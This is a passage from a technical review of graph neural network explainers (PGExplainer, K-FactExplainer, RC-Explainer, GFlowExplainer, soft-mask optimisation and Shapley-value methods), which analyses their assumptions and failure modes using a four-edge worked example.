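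These curves are also independent of one another, so they show the uncertainty about each edge but not how the edges are related. In the four-edge example, it is certain that the prediction needs one of c and d, and uncertain only which one. But a user who sees wide curves for both might conclude that neither is clearly important.

### PGExplainer's shared explainer network

GNNExplainer fits a new set of probabilities for every prediction. PGExplainer trains one shared explainer network that produces them for any graph. For a graph prediction, training repeats four steps over many graphs:

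1. Run the trained GNN on the graph and record the final vector of every node.
2. For each edge, join the vectors of its two end nodes and feed them to the explainer network, which returns one number, ω.
3. Convert this number to a probability, θ = 1 / (1 + exp(−ω)).
4. Draw several random graphs from these probabilities, run the GNN on them, and adjust the explainer network so that the outputs come closer to the original ones.

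To explain a prediction about one node, the explainer network also receives that node's vector, because an edge can matter for one node's prediction but not for another's. The comparison in step 4 uses the original probabilities of all classes, whereas GNNExplainer's cross-entropy uses only the predicted class.

Explaining a new graph takes only the first three steps. The time grows in proportion to the number of edges, O(|E|), while GNNExplainer takes O(T|E|) because it runs T rounds of optimisation. The number of weights in the explainer network is fixed, regardless of the graph's size.

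Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer produces explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, but this figure excludes the time to train the explainer network. In Yuan and colleagues' timings on BBBP molecules, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer, including training, when there are at least 23 molecules to explain. The speed-up also varies between implementations. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, timed both methods on six benchmarks and found PGExplainer between 1.1 and 34 times as fast.

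Sharing one network adds a restriction that independence alone doesn't impose. In the four-edge example, the two C neighbours have the same features and the same surroundings, so the GNN gives them the same final vector. Edges c and d then look identical to the explainer network, which must give them the same probability, p. With a and b kept and the same charge of 0.3 per edge, the expected total cost is

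1.6 − 1.4p + p²

This loss is nonlinear in p, with a minimum of 1.11 at p = 0.7. The best subgraph has a loss of 0.90, but reaching it would require different probabilities for c and d. GNNExplainer can give them different probabilities because it has a separate number for each edge and starts from random values.

The tie is harmless here if the user asks for the top three edges, because either c or d completes a sufficient explanation. Ties can do harm in larger patterns. Suppose each C edge were a chain of two edges, and the prediction needed one complete chain. The two inner edges would tie with each other, as would the two outer edges. Unless all four tied, the top two would be one of these pairs, with one edge from each chain, so neither chain would be complete.

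### Several motifs and the locality theorem

Huang and colleagues prove a general result about this restriction in *Factorized Explainer*. They call an explainer r-local if its decision about each node depends only on the part of the graph within r edges of it. PGExplainer is r-local for a GNN with r layers because it uses only the node vectors, which contain no information from more than r edges away.

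The theorem covers labels that are positive when any one of several motifs is present, such as mutagenicity with the motifs NO₂ and NH₂. Huang and colleagues assume that the motifs appear independently, lie more than r edges apart, and sit in an otherwise random graph. The explainer optimizes their corrected version of the information bottleneck, and the expected number of edges in its explanation may not exceed the size of the largest motif. No r-local explainer is optimal if the weight α on the cross-entropy is large enough.

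A local explainer can't coordinate its choices across distant parts of a graph. When either of two distant motifs is enough to explain a positive label, the ideal explainer returns exactly one. A local explainer selects each motif without information about the other, so it must return each one whenever it appears, in case the other is absent. It therefore returns both when both are present.

In their outline of the proof, Huang and colleagues conclude that this exceeds the limit on expected size, but that step holds only if the motifs are common. Two five-edge motifs that each appear in half of all graphs give an expected size of 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 5 = 5, which is exactly the limit. The proof's overall conclusion still seems right in that case, because the objective also penalises what an explanation reveals about the graph. Leaving aside motifs that arise by chance, an explainer that returns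 every motif present reveals 2 bits about the graph, while one that returns the second motif only when the first is absent reveals 1.5 bits and predicts the label just as well.

The theorem therefore doesn't imply that local explainers overlook motifs. A user who wants to find every motif that would have been enough for the prediction might even prefer to see both. The explanation becomes misleading when the user keeps only as many top-ranked edges as one motif contains, and those edges are a mix from both motifs.

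### Combining several explainer networks

The second half of the theorem suggests a remedy. With s motifs, at most s local explainers are enough, provided that something chooses the right one for each graph. Huang and colleagues' K-FactExplainer trains k copies of PGExplainer's network, together with a further network that looks at all the node vectors and gives each copy a weight w. The final probability of an edge is the weighted average

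θ(e) = w₁ · θ₁(e) + … + w_k · θ_k(e)

K-FactExplainer doesn't quite do what the theorem requires, because it averages the copies and then draws the edges independently, while the theorem's explainer picks a single copy. If one copy selects NO₂, another selects NH₂ and each has a weight of 0.5, every edge in both groups gets a probability of 0.5, and the problem of alternatives returns. The method avoids this problem only when nearly all the weight goes to one copy. It also can't separate c from d in the four-edge example, since every copy receives identical inputs for the two edges.

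To test the method on several motifs, Huang and colleagues built BA-4motifs, a set of 1,000 graphs in which each of two labels has two possible motifs. They looked at the top-ranked edges, as many as the largest motif has, and measured how much of the best-covered motif these contained:

| Method | Coverage of one motif | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.114 | 0.737 |
| PGExplainer | 0.433 | 0.755 |
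| K-FactExplainer, 1 network | 0.442 | 0.761 |
| K-FactExplainer, 2 networks | 0.615 | 0.772 |
| K-FactExplainer, 3 networks | 0.712 | 0.789 |

Coverage rises sharply with the number of networks, while AUC barely changes. AUC counts any edge in any motif as correct, so a list with half of one motif and half of another can still score well. A study that reports only AUC can therefore miss the failure the theorem describes.

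On older benchmarks, with k chosen by hand, K-FactExplainer achieved a higher AUC than PGExplainer: 0.974 versus 0.825 on BA-Community, 0.770 versus 0.679 on Tree-Grid, and 0.915 versus 0.843 on MUTAG. The gain on MUTAG is uncertain because PGExplainer's AUC there had a standard deviation of 0.16 between runs. In a separate test that varied the number of networks from 1 to 60, the AUC on BA-Community rose from 0.850 to 0.952. The extra networks add little time. An explanation on MUTAG took 5.8 milliseconds with 60 networks, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for PGExplainer.

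The locality theorem can't account for the gain on BA-Community, where a single kind of motif determines the labels. Huang and colleagues attribute it to lossy aggregation: the GNN compresses each neighbourhood into a vector of only 20 numbers, and combining several explainer networks makes up for some of the lost information. As a control, they trained GNNs with vectors of 80 numbers:

| Dataset and vector size | 1 network | 10 networks | 60 networks |
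|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Community, 20 | 0.850 | 0.926 | 0.952 |
| BA-Community, 80 | 0.893 | 0.895 | 0.897 |
| Tree-Circles, 20 | 0.758 | 0.774 | 0.778 |
| Tree-Circles, 80 | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.870 |

With the larger vectors, extra networks no longer help, as their account predicts. But on BA-Community, the small vectors with 60 networks still beat the large vectors, which is odd if lost information was the only problem. The control also changes the GNN, and a GNN with larger vectors may rely on somewhat different edges. Still, the experiment shows that a gain from more explainer networks isn't in itself evidence of several motifs.

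### Choosing each edge in light of the earlier ones

Another way to handle dependence is to build the explanation one edge at a time, with each choice depending on the edges already chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* because they consider the independence assumption untenable. In their example, a molecule that a GIN classifies as mutagenic, the contribution of a second bond depends on the first. One nitrogen–oxygen bond from the molecule's NO₂ group gives a probability of 0.72 on its own, and two such bonds together give 0.95. A nitrogen–carbon bond gives 0.31, and adding a double bond between carbons raises this only to 0.35.

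Their method, RC-Explainer, starts with an empty explanation. At each step, a network computes a score for every remaining edge from the edge's own vector and a vector for the explanation so far. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next edge. The reward for adding edge e to the explanation S is

p(ŷ | full graph) · log[ p(ŷ | S with e) / p(ŷ | S) ] ± 1

The first part of the reward measures how much the edge raises the probability of the predicted class, given what the explanation already contains. The last part is +1 if the GNN gives the enlarged explanation the original label and −1 otherwise. Training on many graphs teaches the network to choose edges with high rewards, so it doesn't have to try every edge on the GNN when it explains a new graph.

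In the four-edge example, this handles substitutes well, because d adds nothing once c is in the explanation, and its reward reflects that. Partners remain a problem. If the predicted probability rises with the score, neither a nor b improves the explanation until the other is present, so after choosing c the method has no reason to prefer a or b to d. Wang and colleagues' training objective credits each choice only with the reward of its own step, so a gets no credit for the improvement when b is added.

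RC-Explainer did much better than PGExplainer at preserving predictions with few edges. On Mutagenicity, its top 10 per cent of edges alone reproduced the label for 98.6 per cent of graphs, against 67.4 per cent for PGExplainer and 86.8 per cent for the next-best method, CXPlain. The comparison favours RC-Explainer because its training reward is close to this measure.

Accounting for dependence between edges takes longer, because the network has to rescore the remaining edges at each step. Ranking all M edges takes M(M + 1)/2 scores, which is 496 for an average molecule of 31 edges in Mutagenicity and about 177,000 for an average graph of 595 edges in REDDIT-MULTI-5K, a set of online discussion networks. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, RC-Explainer took 26 times as long per graph as PGExplainer on Mutagenicity and about 1,100 times as long on REDDIT-MULTI-5K. It was nearly four times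 as fast as GNNExplainer on Mutagenicity but 11 times slower on REDDIT-MULTI-5K. Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the number of candidate edges before the search starts.

The later choices are also less reliable than the first ones. Wang and colleagues found that after RC-Explainer has selected the most influential edges, it picks the rest more or less at random. In one failure case from Visual Genome, a set of images described as graphs of objects, the relation "surfboard on water" was almost enough for the network to recognise a surfing scene. RC-Explainer then added "footprint on sand", which is not connected to the first relation. Wang and colleagues link such additions to a steep drop in accuracy when the explanation grows from 10 to 20 per cent of the edges, since the network had not been trained on disconnected fragments.

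### Drawing good subgraphs in proportion to their reward

RC-Explainer learns to find sequences with high rewards. GFlowExplainer, which Li and colleagues introduced, instead learns to draw each subgraph with a probability proportional to its reward, so several good explanations can appear. It builds a connected subgraph node by node, starting at the target node. For a graph prediction, a separate network picks the starting node.

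The method treats probability as a flow, like water through pipes, from each partial subgraph to the larger ones made by adding a node. Training adjusts the flows until the amount entering each partial subgraph equals the amount leaving it, and the amount ending at each finished subgraph equals its reward. The probability of adding a particular node is its share of the flow leaving the current subgraph. The method treats different orders of adding the same nodes as leading to the same subgraph. RGExplainer, an earlier method, treats each order as a separate sequence and needs a pre-training stage to handle them.

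Suppose that in the four-edge example the reward is proportional to the score, and consider only explanations with three edges. GFlowExplainer should then draw {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} a third of the time each, which preserves c and d as alternatives instead of treating them as independent. But because it samples in proportion to reward, it should also draw {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} a sixth of the time each, although they score only 1.

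Li and colleagues set the reward to the exponential of the negative prediction loss. With the usual loss of −log p(ŷ), the reward is p(ŷ), so the sampler draws a subgraph that gives the predicted class a probability of 0.9 only 1.8 times as often as one that gives it 0.5. A user should therefore run the network on each drawn subgraph before treating it as an explanation.

GFlowExplainer takes 3 to 11 milliseconds per explanation on the six benchmarks, about the same as PGExplainer. Training is slower, taking roughly 7 to 20 minutes (50 to 100 passes through the data at 7 to 12 seconds each). Li and colleagues also cap the sequences at 20 nodes. Finding the valid ways to reach each subgraph would normally require repeatedly checking which nodes would disconnect it if removed, so they derive a rule that updates this information as each node is added.

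The method's AUC against planted motifs was 0.964 on Tree-Cycles and 0.982 on Tree-Grid, compared with 0.574 and 0.673 for PGExplainer. On BA-Community it reached 0.938, below the 0.957 of DEGREE, which traces the influence of groups of nodes through the network's calculation and searches greedily for the most influential groups. These scores measure agreement with one reference answer, not whether the method samples different sufficient explanations in the right proportions, which is its main advantage over an independent distribution. Because the method requires explanations to be connected, it also can't return two distant motifs together.

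GNNExplainer users can look for alternatives more simply by forbidding one edge of the explanation and rerunning the search. In the four-edge example, if the first search returns {a, b, c}, forbidding c should produce {a, b, d} with the same score of 2, which shows that d can replace c. Forbidding a lowers the best possible score to 1, so a has no substitute. This method takes one extra search for each edge in the explanation. Finding no substitute is weaker evidence than finding one, because the optimiser may have missed a substitute.

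## Using fractional edges and rounding them

Gradient descent needs a soft mask because a hard mask can't change in small steps. With a soft mask, one run of the network and one backward pass give the slope of the loss for every edge. Deleting edges one at a time would take 100 runs on a graph with 100 edges.

GNNExplainer stores an unrestricted number for each edge and converts it to a weight with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Ying and colleagues adjust these numbers over 100 to 300 steps. Some networks, such as a standard GIN, ignore edge weights and need a small change first. In *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, Guerra, Spinelli and colleagues (2022) modify GIN to multiply each neighbour's vector by the edge's weight before summing the vectors.

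### From the average loss to the loss at the average

Instead of averaging the loss over random subgraphs, GNNExplainer computes it on a single graph that uses the edge probabilities as weights. In symbols, it replaces

E[ H(Y | S) ] with H(Y | E[S])

where S is a random subgraph, E is the average over draws and H is the entropy loss.

Ying and colleagues justify this step with Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one that curves upwards, the value at the average of several inputs is never higher than the average of the values at those inputs. They acknowledge that neural networks are not convex, but report that with suitable penalties the search often finds good explanations anyway.

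They also call the new loss an upper bound on the old one, but under convexity it is a lower bound. Lowering it therefore doesn't limit how high the true average loss can be, as lowering an upper bound would, so even a convex loss would not fully justify the step.

The four-edge example contains errors in both directions. If every edge has weight 0.5, the two A messages add up to m = 1 and the two C messages to n = 1:

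| Part of the score | One graph with all weights at 0.5 | Average over the 16 hard subgraphs |
|---|---|---|
| A edges: ReLU(m − 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| C edges: n − ReLU(n − 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

Two half-strength A messages are never enough for the first point, although a quarter of the hard subgraphs contain both A edges. Two half-strength C messages are always enough for the second point, although a quarter of the hard subgraphs contain neither C edge, and the totals agree only because this error cancels the first.

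The slopes that guide the search don't cancel. For the true average, raising any of the four weights improves the score at a rate of 0.5. On the weighted graph, the rate is 0 for a and b and 1 for c and d (taking the slope of ReLU at its corner as 0, as software usually does). With a penalty of 0.3 per edge, a search using the true average would at first raise all four weights, while one using the weighted graph would lower a and b.

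### PGExplainer's temperature

PGExplainer averages over random graphs, but a yes/no draw has no useful slope either. Luo and colleagues therefore use the binary concrete distribution, a smoothed version of the draw:

weight = σ( (log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ )

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, ω is the explainer network's output for the edge, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. All the randomness is in ε, so for a fixed ε the weight changes smoothly with ω, and gradients can flow back to the explainer network.

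At any temperature, the weight exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(ω), which is the edge's probability θ. The temperature determines how close the weights come to 0 or 1. For an edge with θ = 0.5:

| Temperature | Weight when ε = 0.8 | Draws within 0.1 of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 89% |

Luo and colleagues lower the temperature only from 5 to 2, so PGExplainer trains almost entirely on graphs with fractional edges. Even an edge with a probability of 0.9 has a median weight of only 0.75 at the final temperature.

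They chose these values because low temperatures can hinder training. The slope of a weight w with respect to ω is w(1 − w)/τ. For ε = 0.8 and θ = 0.5, the slope is 0.11 at a temperature of 2 but only about 0.00001 at 0.1. At low temperatures, most draws therefore barely affect the explainer network, while the few with weights near 0.5 have steep slopes, up to 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. This makes training noisy.

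### Penalties on size and indecision

GNNExplainer's size penalty adds 0.005 times the sum of the weights to the loss, and PGExplainer uses a similar term with a coefficient of 0.05. Luo and colleagues also describe a budget version, ReLU(total weight − B), which is zero until the total weight exceeds B.

A size penalty doesn't force edge weights to be 0 or 1. In the four-edge example, the mask (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) scores the full 2 because the two half-strength C messages add up to one full message. Its total weight is 3, the same as for {a, b, c}, so both masks get the same size penalty.

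An entropy penalty can. For each edge it charges

− w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w)

which is 0 when w is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.69, when w is 0.5. The fractional mask has an average entropy of 0.35 and {a, b, c} has none.

The entropy penalty also makes early steps harder to reverse. Its slope is zero at 0.5, but it pushes a weight of 0.51 towards 1 and a weight of 0.49 towards 0. GNNExplainer's weights start at random values around 0.5. He et al. show that the penalty has no effect on average at the start, and afterwards tends to reinforce the direction of the first step. In PGExplainer, the penalty can't separate edge c from edge d, because the shared explainer network gives both the same probability.

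These penalties matter more on some datasets than on others. Luo and colleagues found that PGExplainer did well on their synthetic datasets without either penalty, except on BA-Community, where the entropy penalty was important.

### Turning weights into a subgraph

Most users want a subgraph, so the explainer has to round the weights. It can keep all edges above a threshold, or keep the k edges with the highest weights. The mask (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) gives different answers under different rules:

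| Rule | Edges kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight above 0.5 | a, b | 1 |
| Weight of 0.5 or more | a, b, c, d | 2 |
| Top three, with ties broken at random | a, b and either c or d | 2 |

The first rule loses half the score, even though the soft mask had the full score. It drops c and d because neither passes the threshold, but together their messages supplied one point.

Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that keeps at least a target number of edges, and they keep all tied edges. With a target of three, their rule returns all four edges in this example. They then keep only the connected piece around the target node or, for a graph prediction, the largest connected piece. The final subgraph can therefore lack edges with high weights.

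Running the network on the rounded subgraph shows whether rounding has changed the output. If it has, as in the first row of the table, the user can lower the threshold or raise k until the output recovers. An AUC computed from the raw weights can't reveal this problem because it never involves rounding.

### Evidence that exists only at fractional weights

Fractional weights can also produce signals that no subgraph of the input contains. Guerra and colleagues use the term "introduced evidence" for this problem, which researchers first described for explanations of image classifiers. In the four-edge example, suppose the model's score has an additional term:

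4n − 8 · ReLU(n − 0.5) + 4 · ReLU(n − 1)

This term is 0 when n is 0, 1 or 2, so the new model gives the same score as the old one on all 16 subgraphs. But at n = 0.5 the term is 2, so a mask with a weight of 0.5 on c and 0 on everything else scores 2.5, more than the full graph. Rounding c up gives a score of 1, and dropping it gives 0.

Ordinary training may not remove such behaviour, because a network trained only on whole edges may never receive the inputs that would expose it. The example is extreme, but it shows that a soft mask can produce different explanations for two networks that give the same output on every subgraph.

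Guerra and colleagues use a straight-through estimator to avoid giving the network fractional inputs. They draw soft weights as in PGExplainer, round them to 0 or 1, and run the network on the resulting subgraph. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so in the backward pass they ignore it and apply the gradient to the soft weights. They also drop the entropy penalty because it no longer seemed to help.

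The network now receives only whole edges, but the gradient is still approximate. With every probability at 0.5 in the original four-edge model, the average straight-through slope of the score with respect to an edge's weight is 0.25 for a and b and 0.75 for c and d. These values are halfway between the true slopes, which are all 0.5, and the soft mask's slopes. With a penalty of 0.3 per edge, the search still lowers the probabilities of a and b at first.

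Guerra and colleagues changed both the network and the explainer, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of hard masks. They explained a network that reads many altered copies of each graph, for example with one node or edge removed, and compared the results with PGExplainer on an ordinary GIN. On Mutagenicity, the AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across eight configurations, against 0.63 for the GIN. Their method also makes the final explanations fractional again, because it adds up the masks from all the copies and rescales the total.

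### The multilinear extension

*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) analyses the gap between a network's prediction on a weighted graph and its average prediction over subgraphs. The paper covers self-explaining networks, which choose a subgraph and predict from it, but many of these make the same substitution as GNNExplainer.

Chen and colleagues call the average output over subgraphs with independently drawn edges the multilinear extension, or F. They prove that using a weighted graph instead generally gives a different value from F, even in a linear network, if the network has more than one round. The three-node chain x–y–t from the discussion of walks is an example. After two rounds, the target t has the value 7 with the edge y–t and 1 without it, so keeping that edge half the time gives an average of 4. If the edge instead has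 a weight of 0.5 in both rounds, t ends at 3.75.

The difference comes from the value that travels from t to y and back. It crosses the edge twice, so the soft mask multiplies it by 0.5² = 0.25. A hard edge is either present for both crossings or absent for both, so the average multiplier is 0.5. In a linear network with independent edges, only walks that cross the same edge more than once cause a difference. Nonlinear units add errors like those in the four-edge example.

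To measure the consequences, Chen and colleagues replaced the edge weights with random ones and recorded how much the predictions changed. For GSAT, a leading self-explaining network, they changed a half to a third as much as when the network averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between the explanation and the prediction.

One proposed remedy, GMT-lin, applies the edge weights in only one round, so the same weight is never multiplied twice along a walk. Another, GMT-sam, draws several hard subgraphs and averages the predictions. With GIN as the underlying network, GMT-sam raised the AUC from GSAT's 0.805 to 0.865 on MNIST-75sp, a set of handwritten digits in graph form. On Spurious-Motif, where part of each graph correlates misleadingly with the label, GMT-sam raised it from GSAT's 0.745 to 0.855 at the weakest correlation tested.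 At the strongest, GMT-lin had a higher AUC than GMT-sam (0.806 against 0.735), so a closer approximation to F doesn't always give a better explanation.

These results don't show how large the gap is for post-hoc explainers. A self-explaining network can adapt to fractional edges during training, while a post-hoc explainer gives them to a network that wasn't trained on them. The remedies also leave the rounding step in place. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) still describes thresholds and top-k selection as the usual ways to turn edge scores into a subgraph, and lists Chen and colleagues' method under top-k.

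Sampling can still be used to check a finished soft mask. A user can draw 100 hard subgraphs from the mask and compare the network's average output on them with its output on the mask itself. For a predicted probability, the standard error of that average is at most 0.05. In the four-edge example, the mask (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) scores 2, while the average over hard subgraphs is 1.75.

### When the mask follows the signs of the gradients

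Soft-mask optimisation can sometimes reduce to something much simpler. He and colleagues consider a network with a single linear round that adds up its messages and chooses between two classes. Its output before the final sigmoid is

z = Σ w(e) · c(e)

where w(e) is the weight of edge e and c(e) is its fixed contribution. If the network predicts the positive class, a higher z means a lower loss. The best mask therefore gives weight 1 to every edge with a positive contribution and weight 0 to every edge with a negative one. Contributions of 3, 0.1 and −2 produce the mask (1, 1, 0), which no longer shows that the first edge contributes 30 times as much as the second.

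For deeper networks, He and colleagues prove a conditional version. If z increases with an edge's weight over the whole range from 0 to 1, the best weight for that edge is 1, and if z decreases over the whole range, it is 0. The result applies to one edge at a time, with the rest of the mask fixed, and leaves out the penalties.

The size penalty changes the cutoff. With a coefficient of α, gradient descent raises a weight only if

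(1 − p) · (slope of z) > α

where p is the current probability of the predicted class. With GNNExplainer's α of 0.005 and a p of 0.99, the slope must exceed 0.5. When the network is very confident, the penalty can therefore remove edges that modestly support the prediction.

He and colleagues first tested the theory on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which ten were red, ten blue and the rest grey. A one-round linear network predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with those from a baseline called Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a 1 if its gradient is above a small cutoff and a 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of masks was 0.998. For a "red" prediction, GNNExplainer gave weights near 0 both to edges from blue nodes, which count against the prediction, and to edges from grey nodes, which don't matter.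 Running it again with "blue" as the target recovered the negative evidence.

On the four-round infection task, the similarity was 0.85. A high score is partly expected, because masks without negative weights are often similar anyway. If half of all edges have positive gradients, a mask that keeps every edge already has a similarity of 0.71 to Positive Gradients. He and colleagues included full and random masks in their comparisons for reference.

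He and colleagues then checked how often the condition holds in GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five rounds, trained on eight real datasets. They varied each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether its gradient changed sign. Few gradients changed sign for node predictions, but almost all did for graph predictions, so the theorem covers hardly any edges in graph predictions. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled Positive Gradients there, which they tentatively attribute to GNNExplainer's penalties.

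The similarity suggests that, for many node predictions, GNNExplainer's hundreds of steps add little to what a single backward pass shows. But a method that looks at edges one at a time can miss edges that substitute for each other. On the full four-edge graph, the slopes are 1 for a and b and 0 for c and d, so Positive Gradients returns {a, b}, with a score of 1. A joint search can do better, because lowering the weight of c makes d matter.

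### Restarts that disagree

GNNExplainer's random starting weights can change which edges it returns. In the four-edge example, a and b have a positive slope only if their weights add up to more than 1. If the starting weights are spread evenly around 0.5, the sum is below 1 in about half of all runs, and a size penalty drives both weights to 0 in those runs. In the other runs, both weights rise to 1 if the penalty is small.

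Di Mauro and colleagues found such instability in trained networks. In the exploratory part of their study, they ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph, with 100 steps per run, and the edge rankings were often only weakly correlated. In a separate pilot, they tried budgets of up to 1,600 steps, more than five times the maximum Ying and colleagues used. They could not certify that the ranking had converged at any budget, and restarts still disagreed substantially about the top edges.

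These results come from the PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer on graph classification, so they may not apply equally to node predictions. They still make a single run risky to interpret, and running GNNExplainer for longer may not help.

Restarts can disagree even when the search has worked. If one restart returns {a, b, c} and another returns {a, b, d}, both score 2, so c and d are interchangeable. If a third returns only {c}, it scores 1, so it missed something. Rounding the mask from each restart and running the network on the result distinguishes these cases, and takes one extra run of the network per restart.

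## Scoring edges one at a time or together

Many explainers finish with one number for each node or edge. Users tend to read these numbers as amounts that add up, so that edges with scores of 0.4 and 0.2 together contribute 0.6. This reading is called additive attribution. It approximates the network's output v(S), when only the edges in S are kept, by

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + Σ φ(e), summed over the edges e in S

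where v(∅) is the output with no edges and φ(e) is the score of edge e. A graph with 30 edges then needs 30 scores to stand in for 1.07 billion outputs. The formula is exact if every edge adds a fixed amount to the output. In the four-edge example no choice of scores makes it exact. Edges a and b each give 0 on their own, so both scores would have to be 0, yet together the two edges give 1.

### Shapley values on the four-edge example

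The Shapley value, which SubgraphX uses to score whole subgraphs, is the standard way to choose the scores. In game theory, it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Here the players are edges (or nodes) and the payoff is the network's output. With M edges, the score of edge e is

φ(e) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with e) − v(S) ]

summed over all sets S of other edges. The same number comes from adding the edges in a random order, noting how much the output rises when e arrives, and averaging over all orders.

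Edge a raises the score by 1 if b is already there and by 0 otherwise. Since b comes before a in half of all orders, a gets 0.5, and so does b. Edge c raises the score by 1 only if d has not yet arrived, which is also true in half of all orders. So c and d get 0.5 as well. The four values add up to 2, the score of the full graph, but they hide a large difference:

| | a or b | c or d |
|---|---|---|
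| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score with only this edge | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in score when only this edge is deleted | 1 | 0 |

A user who wants the top three edges has to break a four-way tie. Two of the four possible choices, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}, score only 1. If the user instead adds the values to predict a subgraph's score, the prediction is off by 0.5 for eight of the 16 subgraphs.

A better formula for single scores wouldn't fix this without giving up at least one of the four properties that Muschalik and colleagues list. Only the Shapley value has all four: the scores add up to the total change in output, interchangeable players get equal scores, players that never change the output get 0, and the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. The four-edge score adds one point that depends only on a and b to another that depends only on c and d, so these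 properties force each point to be split equally between its two edges.

### Interactions between pairs

The missing information is in the interaction of two edges, the part of their joint effect that the sum of their separate effects leaves out:

interaction(i, j) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

For a and b this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for c and d it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Every other pair has an interaction of 0. A positive value indicates synergy, and a negative value indicates redundancy. These two interactions, together with the separate effects of a, b, c and d (0, 0, 1 and 1), reproduce the scores of all 16 subgraphs. For example, the sum for {a, b, c} is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

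This formula starts from an empty graph, so it can miss larger groups. If a prediction needs three edges at once, any one or two of them give 0, so every pair has an interaction of 0. The Shapley interaction index avoids this by averaging a pair's interaction over different sets of other edges present in the graph. In this example, a pair's interaction is 0 without the third edge and 1 with it, so the index is 0.5 for each pair. This shows that the edges work together, but a user would need the three-way interaction to see that all three are necessary.

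Interactions also depend on the output scale. Suppose two edges each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. On the logit scale, they don't interact. As probabilities, the outputs are 0.50 with neither edge, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28. The edges appear redundant only because the probability curve flattens near 1.

### What exact values cost, and how to approximate them

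Computing Shapley values from the definition requires the model's output for every subset of edges. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact computation is intractable for several kinds of neural network, including ReLU networks, even when the features are independent. The results include Shapley values that give absent features a fixed baseline value.

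Sampling is the simplest way around this. Drawing 100 random orders of 30 edges and adding the edges one by one takes 3,100 runs. In the four-edge example, each order gives an edge either 0 or 1, so the standard error of a score after 100 orders is 0.05. Interactions are harder to estimate because they combine more outputs, each with its own sampling error.

For node predictions, an explainer can also leave out players that can't affect the output. GraphSVX (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) considers only nodes in the target's computation graph, since all others have a Shapley value of exactly 0. It also drops features of the target whose values are close to average, which is an approximation. It then samples node masks and feature masks separately. With ten nodes and ten features, this lowers the number of masks from about a million to 2,048, but it leaves most combinations of node and feature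 masks untested.

A recent alternative is to fit a model that is easier to analyse. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) runs the GNN on a sample of masked versions of one graph and trains a tensor network to predict the outputs. The tensor network has a small array of numbers for each node and connects the arrays along the graph's edges. It represents interactions between distant nodes through the arrays of the nodes between them, so the size of the arrays limits which interactions it can capture. Once trained, it gives Shapley values and interactions without further runs of the GNN.

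Heidari and Rabusseau prove that if the surrogate's error never exceeds ε, its Shapley values are off by at most 2ε, pair interactions by 4ε and three-way interactions by 8ε. On Mutagenicity graphs with at most 20 nodes, its Shapley values had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 to the exact ones, and its pair interactions 0.969. Three-way interactions, which have the loosest bound, were fragile. Their similarity to the exact values rose from 0.48 to 0.91 when the training sample included more masks that differ by a single edge or triangle.

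Training the surrogate takes time, though. In one comparison on 20 molecules, a single explanation took 198 seconds with the surrogate and 12 seconds with GraphSHAP-IQ, an exact method. For 100 queries about the same graph, the surrogate was faster, taking 407 seconds compared with 1,158. But the comparison reran GraphSHAP-IQ for every query, although GraphSHAP-IQ could store and reuse its interactions.

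### Values that follow the graph

The Shapley value gives equal weight to all sets of a given size, whether or not their members are connected. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GStarX*, consider this a poor fit for graphs. In one of their examples, a graph of words represents a sentence containing "good-natured" and "not a bad way". The Shapley value of "good" takes into account sets that include "not" without "bad". The combination "not good" in these sets lowers the value of "good", even though the two words are not directly linked in the graph.

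GStarX uses the Hamiache–Navarro value instead, which is based on the surplus from cooperation between a set S and a neighbouring node j:

surplus = v(S with j) − v(S) − v({j})

The method adds a small share of this surplus to the value of S, does the same for all sets and neighbours, and repeats this until the values settle. A node's final value is its score. This resembles message passing, since nearby nodes affect each other most. In a chain of nodes 1–2–3, the Shapley value of node 1 weights its effect by 1/6 when only node 3 is present and by 1/3 when nodes 2 and 3 both are. GStarX lowers these weights to 0 and 1/4. In the sentence, "good" had a normalised score of 0.115 with GStarX and 0.037 with GraphSVX.

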